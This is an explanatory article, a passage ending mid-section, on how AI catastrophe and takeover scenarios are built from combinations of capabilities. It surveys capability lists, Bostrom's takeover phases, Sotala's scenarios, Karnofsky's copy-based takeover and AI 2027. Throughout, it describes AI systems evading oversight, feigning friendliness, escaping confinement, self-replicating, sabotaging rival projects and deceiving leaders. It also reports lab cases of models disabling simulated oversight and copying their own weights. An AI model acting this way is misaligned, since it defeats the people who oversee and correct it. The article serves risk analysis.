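# Capability combinations as a route to catastrophe: how AI risk scenarios are built from enabling abilities

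## What a threat model is, and which capabilities the main lists name

Many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause very large harm divide the path to that harm into steps and list the abilities that an AI system, or a person using one, would need at each step. These abilities include breaking into computers, persuading people, and building better AI. Developers and regulators use such accounts to decide what to test a new system for and what safeguards to put around it. Most of the scenarios require several abilities together, which makes them hard to assess.

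As a hypothetical example, suppose someone asks an AI system to cut off a country's electricity for a month in midwinter. The system would need three abilities to succeed. It would have to break into the computers that run the grid, persuade an engineer that the first alarms are false, and carry its plan through weeks of repairs and countermeasures, because an outage that ended the same evening would not be catastrophic.

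### The terms, applied to the blackout

This story becomes a threat model when someone writes it out in full, naming the culprit, the steps and what each step requires. Here a person gives the order, so the case is misuse. If the system worked towards the blackout against the wishes of its developers and users, the case would be misalignment, and the threat model would need an extra step in which the system avoids detection by the people who run it.

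A capability is something a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. Breaking in, persuading and planning are the enabling capabilities of the blackout, because without any one of them a step fails or becomes much harder. A system's capability profile is the full set of its abilities and the level of each. A scenario is conjunctive if it happens only when several conditions all hold, and the bottleneck is the missing or weakest ability that holds back the whole chain. Part of a scenario can instead be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough. In the blackout, this would be the case if cutting the power lines would work as well as breaking into the computers.

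Propensity is how inclined a system is to use an ability in a certain way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes work on propensities as the study of how often and why AI systems use the capabilities that could undermine human control. Propensity determines whether the system refuses the order in the misuse version of the blackout, and whether it would ever begin on its own in the misalignment version. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in advanced models, treats loss of control as requiring both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

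*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the environment offers a system. It treats permissions separately, as the authorisations a system has to use its capabilities through those affordances. A network connection to the grid is an affordance, and a password that allows the system to switch off a substation is a permission. Removing both would prevent the blackout but leave the system's capabilities unchanged. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to consider propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. The Code obliges them to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

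Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. A system that can break into networks adds little for a group that already employs excellent hackers, but it may give a group of amateurs the one ability they lacked. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how people with and without the system perform on the same task. A system can therefore score high when tested alone but provide little uplift, if its users could have done the work anyway.

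The last term is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A rule might require strict access controls for any system that can break into a well-defended network unaided. Companies that sign the European Code (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) commit to defining "systemic risk tiers", describing the safeguards each tier requires, and estimating when one of their models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Several AI developers also include such thresholds in their own policies.

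### Nine dangerous capabilities

A threat model needs a list of abilities to draw on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an early one for a hypothetical superintelligence. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) later listed nine dangerous capabilities for the models that companies were then building. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a number of research organisations. They wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for the propensity to apply them harmfully.

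1. Cyber-offence: finding weaknesses in hardware, software or data, writing code that exploits them, and acting sensibly inside a network without setting off its defences. A coding assistant with this ability could also plant subtle bugs for later use.
2. Deception: making false statements believable, predicting how a person will react to a lie, and keeping track of what to hold back. Passing for a human belongs here too.
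3. Persuasion and manipulation: shaping what people believe, even towards untruths, and getting them to do things that they would otherwise not do.
4. Political strategy: the planning and social insight that an actor needs to gain and use influence where many parties are in play. A possible sign is a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs.
5. Weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons, helping to build new ones, or making discoveries that open the way to novel kinds.
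6. Long-horizon planning: making plans with many interdependent steps and adapting them to obstacles and opponents, in unfamiliar settings and without much trial and error.
7. AI development: building new AI systems, improving existing ones at dangerous tasks, or making the people who do this work much more productive.
8. Situational awareness: telling training, testing and real use apart, and having facts about itself, such as which company trained it and where the servers stand.
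9. Self-proliferation: breaking out of the local environment, getting past monitoring, earning money, buying computing power with it and running many further AI systems.

The entries vary widely in scope. Situational awareness is a fairly narrow ability, whereas self-proliferation is nearly a whole scenario, with a break-in, a business and an expansion. They also overlap, since breaking out of an environment may require cyber-offence, and skilful cyber-offence includes evading detection. The nine entries are therefore not independent obstacles, and a system that gets much better at one will often get better at others. Shevlane and his co-authors present the list as incomplete. They left out abilities that are useful for almost everything, such as understanding text and browsing the internet, although these are relevant to the same risks. In the blackout, for example, the system must be able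 to read the grid's technical manuals as well as break in.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" roughly defines "extreme" in two ways. One is the scale of damage, such as tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. The other is disruption of the social and political order, such as war between states, a marked decline in public debate, or a large loss of power by people, their governments and the organisations they run. This bar is far below human extinction, and a month without electricity in winter might well meet it through the scale of damage alone. The quality of public debate is much harder to measure than the number of deaths, so two readers could agree on every fact about an event and still disagree on whether it was extreme.

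They expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, but they don't demonstrate this, and they leave the question of which combinations would be worst to further research. In a footnote, they point out that causing harm on such a scale is normally hard, and that even determined, well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. This gives some support to their claim, because if one skill were enough, some group would probably have succeeded by now.

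The same passage adds that a missing capability can sometimes come from elsewhere. The user may have it, or the system may hand the task to hired people or other AI systems. This makes the first claim much less reassuring than it seems. A system that is very bad at persuasion could still cause the blackout if its user telephoned the engineer. The available help can also change after a test, because a model might later use other models that did not exist when it was tested.

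They therefore propose a rule of thumb that treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both. Anyone who deploys such a model would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that it will behave as intended. Shevlane and colleagues have reason to set propensity aside at this first stage. They expect tests of propensity to be the hardest to build, since good behaviour has to hold across a huge variety of settings, and a model with situational awareness could behave well just because it is being tested.

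The rule doesn't specify how much outside help to assume. Suppose a skilled group supplies the persuasion and the planning, and the model only breaks into the network. On a strict reading, the model's profile is not sufficient for the harm, so the rule misses a real danger. If unlimited help is allowed, almost any useful model counts as highly dangerous, because a sufficiently expert group needs very little from it. One middle course is to assess uplift, which is what the model adds for a particular kind of user. But the verdict then applies to a model together with a type of user, and someone has to write a threat model that specifies which users to consider. Shevlane and his co-authors concede that nobody can foresee all the plausible pathways to extreme harm, especially for highly capable models that might find their own. They also leave aside risks that depend especially heavily on wider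 social, political and economic forces because, they argue, testing a model reveals little about them.

### Capabilities for escaping control

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives another list for a narrower scenario, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. The series grew out of the AI Safety Summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition. For the scenario to occur, three things would have to be present at once: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity.

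The Report lists seven capabilities in a table, which it also describes as a selection. Agentic capabilities cover acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks and using many kinds of tools. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what people believe and what motivates them, and oversight evasion means getting round monitoring or disabling it. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to make and maintain copies or variants of itself. Deception, situational awareness and persuasion mean much the same as in the 2023 list. The Report defines all seven in terms of observable outputs and their effects, so using a word like "deception" assumes nothing about consciousness.

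The table below compares the two lists. Its three roles are this reference's own sorting and come from neither source.

| Role in a scenario | In both lists | Only in the list of Shevlane and colleagues | Only in the table of Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm directly | Persuasion | Cyber-offence; weapons acquisition; political strategy | None |
| Sustains a plan | Long-horizon planning (agentic capabilities); situational awareness; deception; self-proliferation (autonomous replication) | None | Theory of mind; oversight evasion |
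| Produces further abilities | None | AI development | None |

Some placements are debatable. Persuasion can do harm by itself, for example through mass manipulation, or it can merely keep a plan going, as it does with the engineer in the blackout. Self-proliferation sustains a plan because a system with copies elsewhere is hard to shut down, but it also brings in money and computing power, which the system can use to gain new abilities. The two entries in the right-hand column are not entirely new either. The 2023 list covers parts of theory of mind under deception and political strategy, and parts of oversight evasion under cyber-offence and self-proliferation.

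The bigger difference is in the top row. Almost everything in the 2026 table helps a system to stay hidden, stay running or keep working towards a goal, and very little of it injures anyone. The table concerns loss of control, which can happen without great damage. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared this to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without causing the internet to collapse. To get from escape to catastrophe, a threat model has to add a further step that involves a harmful ability. The 2025 report noted that researchers had described such pathways only in general terms.

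Bengio and his co-authors also discuss cyber-offence and AI development in their text, although the cells for both are empty. They write that offensive capabilities could deter or prevent other actors from regaining control, and that automating AI research could accelerate loss-of-control scenarios. They cover weapons in a separate chapter on misuse. The corresponding table in the 2025 edition had ten entries, including cyber-offence, AI development, and general research and development. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* again included cyber attacks and AI research among control-undermining capabilities, together with the ability to earn or seize money and computing resources.

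The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* pointed out that some capabilities, AI development in particular, can enable others, which is another reason to give AI development its own row. Most entries in a capability profile describe what a system could do when it was tested, but a system that can develop AI may change the rest of its profile. For example, a system that cannot break into the power grid could get around that limit if it can train a second system that does. How far real systems can do this is an empirical question, but the possibility means that the nine entries cannot be read as a simple checklist.

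Other papers divide the risk differently. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows from criminology and uses three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. It thus treats evasion as a separate factor alongside capability, and the capabilities it names are autonomy, cyber-offence and those relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses eight properties. Four of them, agency, persuasion, situational awareness and autonomous replication, are familiar from the lists above, and a fifth, strategic deception, is close to an item on those lists. The other three are closer to propensities: reward hacking, in which a system scores well through a loophole without doing the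 intended task; goal misgeneralisation, in which it carries a wrong lesson from training into new settings; and self-preservation. Mixing the two kinds is reasonable in a survey of evidence, but a positive finding can then show either an ability or a tendency. A tendency to exploit loopholes, for example, may be harmless in a weak system and serious in a strong one.

### What combination would be enough

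In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that loss of control would require AI systems to use several capabilities together and in sequence, over long periods and in the real world, and that existing systems could not do this. Laboratory studies had shown some of these capabilities individually. Models had disabled simulated oversight when told to reach a goal at all costs, and in one study a model copied what it treated as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Systems were weakest at sustained autonomous work, although the length of task that AI agents could manage had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. Such judgements become outdated quickly, and Bengio and colleagues expected the underlying abilities to keep improving.

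They also acknowledged that experts do not agree on what combination of capabilities loss of control would require, or at what level. A few months earlier, *The Loss of Control Playbook* had reported no clear consensus on which capabilities and propensities are necessary, which smaller abilities make them up, or what level of each is critical. Some of this disagreement may never go away, because the answer depends on more than the system itself. The minimum rises when oversight improves and varies with what people connect the system to. Bengio and his co-authors list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence. Without it, disputes about which capabilities would be sufficient are hard to settle.

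Even with agreed thresholds, it would be hard to tell when a system has become dangerous, because capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well. Research on single abilities is of limited help. Uuk and colleagues rated the quality of 19 studies on models available up to mid-2025, one property at a time, and they list as a limitation that they did not model how the properties contribute jointly. In the blackout example, a regulator could set one threshold for breaking into networks, another for persuasion and a third for planning. A system slightly below all three would pass every check, and the regulator could not tell from the three scores whether the system could keep the power off for a month.

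## Takeover scenarios assembled from capabilities

Takeover scenarios describe how abilities could work together, which a list of capability scores does not show. In these scenarios, a system uses its abilities in sequence, each one helping it gain the next or get past an obstacle, until people can no longer stop it. The best-known example is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and many later authors build on it or argue against it.

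### Bostrom's superpowers and the phases of his story

Bostrom picks out six abilities that would matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world, and calls them "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them together with their uses:

- Intelligence amplification: raising its own intelligence.
- Strategising: reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents.
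- Social manipulation: winning support, steering what people do, and getting free of human control.
- Hacking: stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and again escaping control.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover.

Nearly all of this reappears in Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list, where earning money is part of self-proliferation. But Bostrom sets a much higher bar, counting an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of global civilisation can do together. The world's best hacker would fall far short, because the comparison is with every security team and intelligence service combined. The bar also rises whenever the defenders improve.

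The scenario has four phases. In the first, which Bostrom calls pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The second, recursive self-improvement, begins when the system does most of this work. Each improvement speeds up the next, leading to an intelligence explosion, and the system may develop any superpowers it still lacks. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes. In the fourth, overt implementation, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps starting by killing the people who could oppose it.

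The hypothetical blackout required the ability to break in, persuade and plan from the start. Bostrom's seed AI could start with little more than skill at improving AI, because it would gain the other abilities through self-improvement in the second phase. This makes the starting conditions easier to meet, but the scenario still requires several abilities together and depends heavily on the second phase to produce them. If self-improvement made the system excellent at programming but left it poor at deception, its covert preparation would fail.

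### Turning one ability into another

Bostrom claims that a system with some narrow skills could produce a variety of others. Strong skill in AI research, for instance, might let it build its own social skills. In an earlier chapter, covered in *Superintelligence 5* of the same reading group, he distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do as it stands, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do after first building something better suited to the task. Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could in time produce the others, though the time and materials needed vary greatly from case to case.

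The easiest conversion is probably money into computing power. Cloud companies routinely rent out processors, so the system needs funds, a means of payment and an identity that the seller accepts. A human accomplice can supply the last two. Renting a few machines attracts no attention, but renting enough to train a leading model is harder because it means dealing with a small number of suppliers, who have good reason to look closely at their largest customers.

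The plan also needs a source of money. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI that makes trillions of dollars trading shares. Another replied that the world would sooner shut the stock markets permanently than let a single trader dominate them like that. The reply seems right for trillions but much weaker for a few million dollars, which a system could earn without alarming anyone. How much a few million would help depends on the rest of the plan.

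Using research skill to gain social skill is a longer route. The system would have to obtain data on how people respond, train a new version of itself or a separate model, and check whether the result persuades anyone. AI companies have produced fluent and often persuasive conversational models in broadly this way, which shows that the approach can work. But they had large data centres and many users whose reactions they could observe, while a system in hiding would at first have neither. It could practise on simulated people instead, but tactics that work on them might fail on real people.

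The reverse conversion, from persuasion to self-improvement, needs less equipment. A very persuasive system could talk human AI researchers into improving it with the computers they already have. Progress would then run at roughly the speed of human research, and each extra person involved would raise the chance that someone notices something wrong.

Turning research into military force or better machines is slower still, because it depends on manufacturing. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, the researcher Kaj Sotala argues that if computers design ever faster computers, their dependence on people to produce the hardware limits the pace. Rapid progress would require automating much of the manufacturing process, though he adds that such automation may already exist by the time anyone builds a general AI.

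Bostrom's claim is therefore strongest for conversions that happen entirely inside computers, and it weakens with each conversion that needs customers, factories or the cooperation of people who might refuse.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts a more basic assumption, that greater intelligence brings power. Bostrom had argued that a slight advantage in mental faculties gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answered that a much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared had brought no such power. He asked what would follow if a supercomputer were to people what an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice and do not rule them. These objections don't rule out a takeover, but they do require the author of a scenario to explain how superior intelligence would get the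 system money, allies or weapons.

### Sotala's crucial capabilities

Sotala complained that most discussion of AI risk followed one plot, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, he writes that people who concentrate on this plot are likely to miss others. They also invite the criticism, which he accepts, that such a specific story has many burdensome details. The post summarises his 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, which sets out many alternative routes, any one of which could lead to disaster.

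Sotala argues that superintelligence is worrying because it would, by assumption, include the mental abilities needed to take over the world. A system with only those abilities, which he calls crucial capabilities, would be just as worrying. His main examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he expects there are more. These capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to full superintelligence, so someone who watches only for superintelligence might overlook a system that is exceptional at one of them and mediocre at most other things. He uses the same idea to answer critics who say superintelligence is no concern because intelligence has many dimensions, since a system can be dangerous without excelling in all of them.

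Sotala distinguishes two levels of capability, because how much is enough depends on the kind of disaster. A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is a lead in technology and other resources that would allow complete world domination. Sotala adds the major strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. The second term covers cases the first leaves out, such as a system that destroys most of humanity and itself in the same attack without ever dominating the world.

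This bar is far higher than the one Shevlane and colleagues set for extreme harm. Sotala also argues that a catastrophe short of extinction could lead to something worse. It might disrupt institutions so much that long-term planning and coordination become harder, and the next out-of-control system could then do more damage.

An author writing about a superintelligence can assume that it overcomes any defence. For a weaker system, the level of ability that makes it dangerous depends on its surroundings, as it does with loss of control. In Sotala's example of biological warfare, the offensive ability that would pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself. If countries became much better at detecting and treating new diseases, an unchanged system that was dangerous one year might not be dangerous the next.

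The danger also depends on what a system has access to. Sotala points out that someone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with only ordinary human intelligence. He therefore thinks many combinations of capabilities short of superintelligence are dangerous. A system that lacks one ability can make up for it with another ability, a position of trust, or a weakness in its target's defences.

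He collects the options in a table, reproduced here with two of his example scenarios in the columns on the right.

| Question | Alternatives | "The wars of the desperate AIs" | "Is humanity feeling lucky?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of strategic advantage | Decisive; major | Major | Decisive |
| Capability at which the AI stops cooperating | Very low to very high | Low | High |
| Source of capability | Individual takeoff (hardware overhang, speed explosion or intelligence explosion); collective takeoff; crucial capabilities (biowarfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation or something else); gradual shift in power | Crucial capabilities | Crucial capabilities |
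| Way to autonomy | Escape (by social manipulation or a technical weakness); voluntary release (for economic or competitive, criminal or terrorist, or ethical or philosophical reasons, from desperation, or from confidence in the AI's values or lack of capability); confined but effectively in control | Escape | Confined but effectively in control |
| Number of AIs | Single; multiple | Multiple | Single |

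A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for general AI and only the right software is missing, so whoever finds it can immediately run thousands or millions of systems. In a speed explosion, machines design ever faster machines. In a gradual shift in power, people hand over one task after another to AI systems because it saves money, until those systems run large parts of society.

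In Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, many developers build systems that do not share human values and are not yet very capable. Many of these systems reason that a rival may be more capable, and they turn against people despite poor odds because they expect the odds to get worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 5% chance of success today. In a year it would have a 20% chance if the opportunity were still open, but there is a 90% chance that a rival will have moved first and closed it. Waiting therefore gives the system a 2% chance (0.20 × 0.10), so it acts now. Most such attempts would presumably fail, but Sotala imagines that several systems with crucial capabilities do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

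In "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google lets a strategic adviser AI guide its decisions on products and strategy, and grows more powerful as a result. The adviser nudges the company towards increasingly questionable actions, which society is by then too weak to stop. It also writes hard-to-understand code that detects and quietly sabotages other AI projects, until Google is the dominant power in the world. Sotala explains elsewhere in the post that an adviser can have this much influence while officially confined if its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. The AI never escapes in this story, and it doesn't use self-proliferation, which is in both lists of dangerous capabilities discussed above.

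If the capability level at which an AI stops cooperating can only be low or high, the table yields 2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 648 outlines. Preventing both kinds of escape from confinement would remove only 144 of them. These counts don't measure probability, because many of the outlines make little sense and some are far more plausible than others. The routes are also not independent. Most require a system that is inclined to act against people's interests, so a reliable way of preventing that inclination would close many of them at once. Sotala is right that people must deal with every pathway, but doing so may take less work than the length of the table suggests.

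### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Sotala allowed for systems that are weaker than a superintelligence in most respects. Holden Karnofsky went further and asked whether systems with roughly human abilities would be enough for a takeover. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that people, for some odd reason, keep building systems with human-like skill at research and planning, and that these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He asks only whether they could succeed and leaves why they would try to other posts.

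Karnofsky's answer rests on the fact that training a system takes far more computing power than running it. He takes estimates of both amounts from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036. Its developer could then use the computing power that went into training to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies can do well-paid work, they can use their earnings to buy or rent more hardware. They can also research ways to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

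Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off their servers, so his scenario relies on what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where the systems can run servers safe from shutdown. Human allies could rent the property, so that on paper it belongs to people. Alternatively, the systems could find security holes in a company's servers and make it look as though the servers were doing normal work. A headquarters could then grow through trading profits, weapons research and further recruits. Karnofsky also argues that the AI systems of many different governments and companies would fail to keep one another in check if they sided with each other against humans.

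Copying lets an AI system use numbers in place of several of Bostrom's superpowers. In a short overview on Cold Takes, Karnofsky marks it as the crucial item in a list that also includes persuasion and manipulation. But copying multiplies only the abilities a system already has. If one copy cannot deceive an auditor, a hundred million copies have the same weakness, and a method that catches one may catch them all. The copies would have to overcome that weakness through research, which is again a conversion of the kind Bostrom described. The scenario also requires a huge population of copies to keep a secret, or at least to look harmless until it has a base.

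The number of copies is also uncertain. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists letting models compute for longer on each problem as one of the four drivers of recent progress. If a system needs a lot of computing power to reach human level on each task, fewer copies can run than Karnofsky's calculation assumes. Cheaper hardware and better software allow more copies, so the estimate could be too high or too low. The argument requires enough copies to rival the people and institutions that would oppose them, but not necessarily several hundred million.

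### The order of abilities in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts dates on a sequence of events much like Bostrom's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project. They wrote it one period at a time, each continuing from the last, then discarded the result and did it again. They drew on trends, war games and expert comments.

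The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that focuses on AI that speeds up AI research in order to stay ahead of China and its American competitors. Its first important model, Agent-1, is good at many things and great at AI research. The same training that teaches it to write code and browse the web makes it a good hacker, and its broad knowledge would substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. At this point in the story, these dangerous abilities are by-products of OpenBrain's pursuit of research ability.

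In AI 2027, Agent-2 triples the speed at which the company finds better algorithms. AI systems then take over all coding and become superintelligent during 2027. The scenario has two endings. The "slowdown" ending is more hopeful. In the "race" ending, the systems mislead the world's leaders and eventually kill everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. Intelligence amplification comes first, as in Bostrom's story, and most of the other abilities follow from it. AI 2027 adds a motive for people to keep developing AI, because anyone who stops expects to lose the race.

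A scenario with dates can be checked against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By mid-2025, the best model had solved 74.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of practical programming, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

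The 65% is an average of measures that differ widely. The AI Futures Project averaged across categories so that the seven predictions about computing power would not dominate the other eight. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding task that a model can manage. Progress on this measure was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The lower figure comes from comparing actual progress with a curve that the project had originally drawn wrongly.

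The order in which abilities arrive matters more to the takeover story than the average pace of progress. The authors reported that AI systems were by then helping a good deal with coding but much less with the other parts of AI research. They estimated that the overall speed-up in research software was well behind schedule. One of the graders said in a discussion on Second Thoughts, a website about AI, that this poor score came mostly from a revised estimate of how large the speed-up had been to begin with. Models gave strong help to human hackers, but it was unclear in February 2026 how well the models could hack on their own. The authors' predictions about biological weapons seemed on track, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their rating of the danger.

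The early links of the chain held up reasonably well, but the link from coding to research as a whole was weaker than the authors had expected. Developers have since published more measurements of AI research automation. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added estimates of the research speed-up and of company revenue to the group's forecasting model. The group's next update, on 10 November 2026, was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

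Within nine months of the grading, the AI Futures Project had thus returned to 2027. Most other forecasters had underestimated progress, whereas AI 2027 had overestimated it. Todd scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found in October 2026 that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected less than happened. Only the heads of AI companies had generally expected too much, and only slightly. AI 2027's good record on revenue and programming in 2025 gives some reason to trust it about the speed of progress. It gives very little reason to trust the later part of the story, which none of these results test, about whether a superintelligence would successfully deceive governments.

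### If general intelligence brings every ability at once

Bostrom, Sotala and AI 2027 all treat abilities as things a system can gain in some order. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), doubt that the order matters much. They understand intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes, and they think a system that became good enough at both in general would also be good at hacking, persuasion and weapons research. They cite humans as a precedent. Natural selection never rewarded anyone for building a moon rocket, but the general ability that helped people hunt and make tools was enough to build one.

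If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a capability list adds little and may give false reassurance. A tester who finds that a model has no skill at designing weapons might relax, even though the next, more general model could gain that skill along with everything else. A critic who refuses to worry until someone names the exact route to disaster would be making a similar mistake, since a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a far stronger program without knowing which moves it will play. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a takeover story about an AI called Sable as an illustration, but their argument does not depend on its details.

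The usual reply to these scenarios is that current AI systems have uneven abilities. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, made this point to the Guardian, and the Romanian outlet Antena 3 reported his comments in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He said that for a scenario like AI 2027 to come true, AI would need many more practical skills that are useful in the complexity of the real world. He also expected the world's enormous inertia to delay complete social change.

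Evidence for the unevenness varies in quality. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) contrasts the large advances of AI agents in coding and research with their weak reception among consumers, such as the disappointing trial of OpenAI's checkout service with Walmart. That is poor evidence about ability, because shoppers may avoid a competent tool that they don't trust or aren't used to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is more useful. The median forecast was about right for a benchmark of advanced mathematics and one of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, so at least one dangerous ability improved faster than expected.

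Unevenness alone does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, however. A system could be brilliant at mathematics and only good at hacking and persuasion, and that might be enough. Unevenness blocks a scenario only if the system's weakest necessary ability is below the level the scenario requires. Yudkowsky and Soares are also writing about systems much more capable than those of 2026, and the uneven abilities of present models are limited evidence about such systems. But their argument gives little guidance for the period before such a system exists. Sotala's mediocre system with one crucial capability belongs to that period, and a list of capabilities may help people notice it. Researchers can test whether abilities rise together.

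The two views conflict less in practice than they seem to. On either view, there is reason for concern when a model scores high on a dangerous ability. A low score is reassuring only about the model tested, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reason not to extend that reassurance to its successors.

### What a written scenario can establish

Writing out every step of a scenario forces an author to make the steps fit together, and exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a general statement such as "the system gains resources". Someone who claims that an AI could take over by trading shares must explain why the exchanges stay open, and Karnofsky had to add the headquarters to his scenario because people could otherwise switch the AI off. A scenario can also reveal a route to takeover that nobody was guarding against. Sotala's story of the trusted adviser, for example, shows readers who think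 of AI risk mainly as escape how an AI could take over without leaving the company.

Coherence is weak evidence that a scenario is likely, though. Aalto University's *Scenario thinking*, written for business planners, describes scenarios as concerning what could happen, not what is likely to happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that *AI 2027* depicts one of many possible futures, but that they aimed for predictive accuracy and considered 2027 the most likely year when they published it. In a post announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen hoped that it would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called it a work of fiction, according to Antena 3. That description fits any scenario about the future, and it is a fair objection only if readers take the details as a forecast.

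Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* states that a conjunctive scenario, which requires all of its conditions, cannot be more probable than the least likely of them, while a disjunctive scenario, which requires only one, cannot be less probable than the most likely. Each detail added to AI 2027 can therefore lower but not raise the chance that events follow that exact course, and each route added to Sotala's table can raise but not lower the chance that some catastrophe occurs. To put a number on either chance, an author has to estimate the probability of every condition, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did for power-seeking AI.

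Shevlane and colleagues conceded that nobody can foresee every route, so no list of routes can be complete either. Sotala allowed for unforeseen ones by including "something else" among the crucial capabilities. If every route in his table were closed, that would be good evidence against the dangers he described, but much weaker evidence that no other dangers exist.

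## Working back from the harm: what extinction or a coup would require

Some researchers start with an outcome and ask what must be true for it to happen, whereas scenario writers usually start with an AI system and follow it forward. For the hypothetical blackout, these researchers would begin with a country that has had no electricity for a month. Whatever cut the power, repair crews must also have failed to restore it for that month. A country that can repair its grid quickly and keep it working therefore has some protection against every version of the scenario, including those nobody has written.

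What an AI catastrophe would require depends on which outcome researchers choose. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use AI "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have no realistic way to regain influence over the future. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, if people hand over decisions one by one until they cannot take them back.

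Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain much more than how it could cause a terrible disaster. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so the explanation has to cover why nobody stops the process in time and why no group survives and adapts. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each of these steps.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

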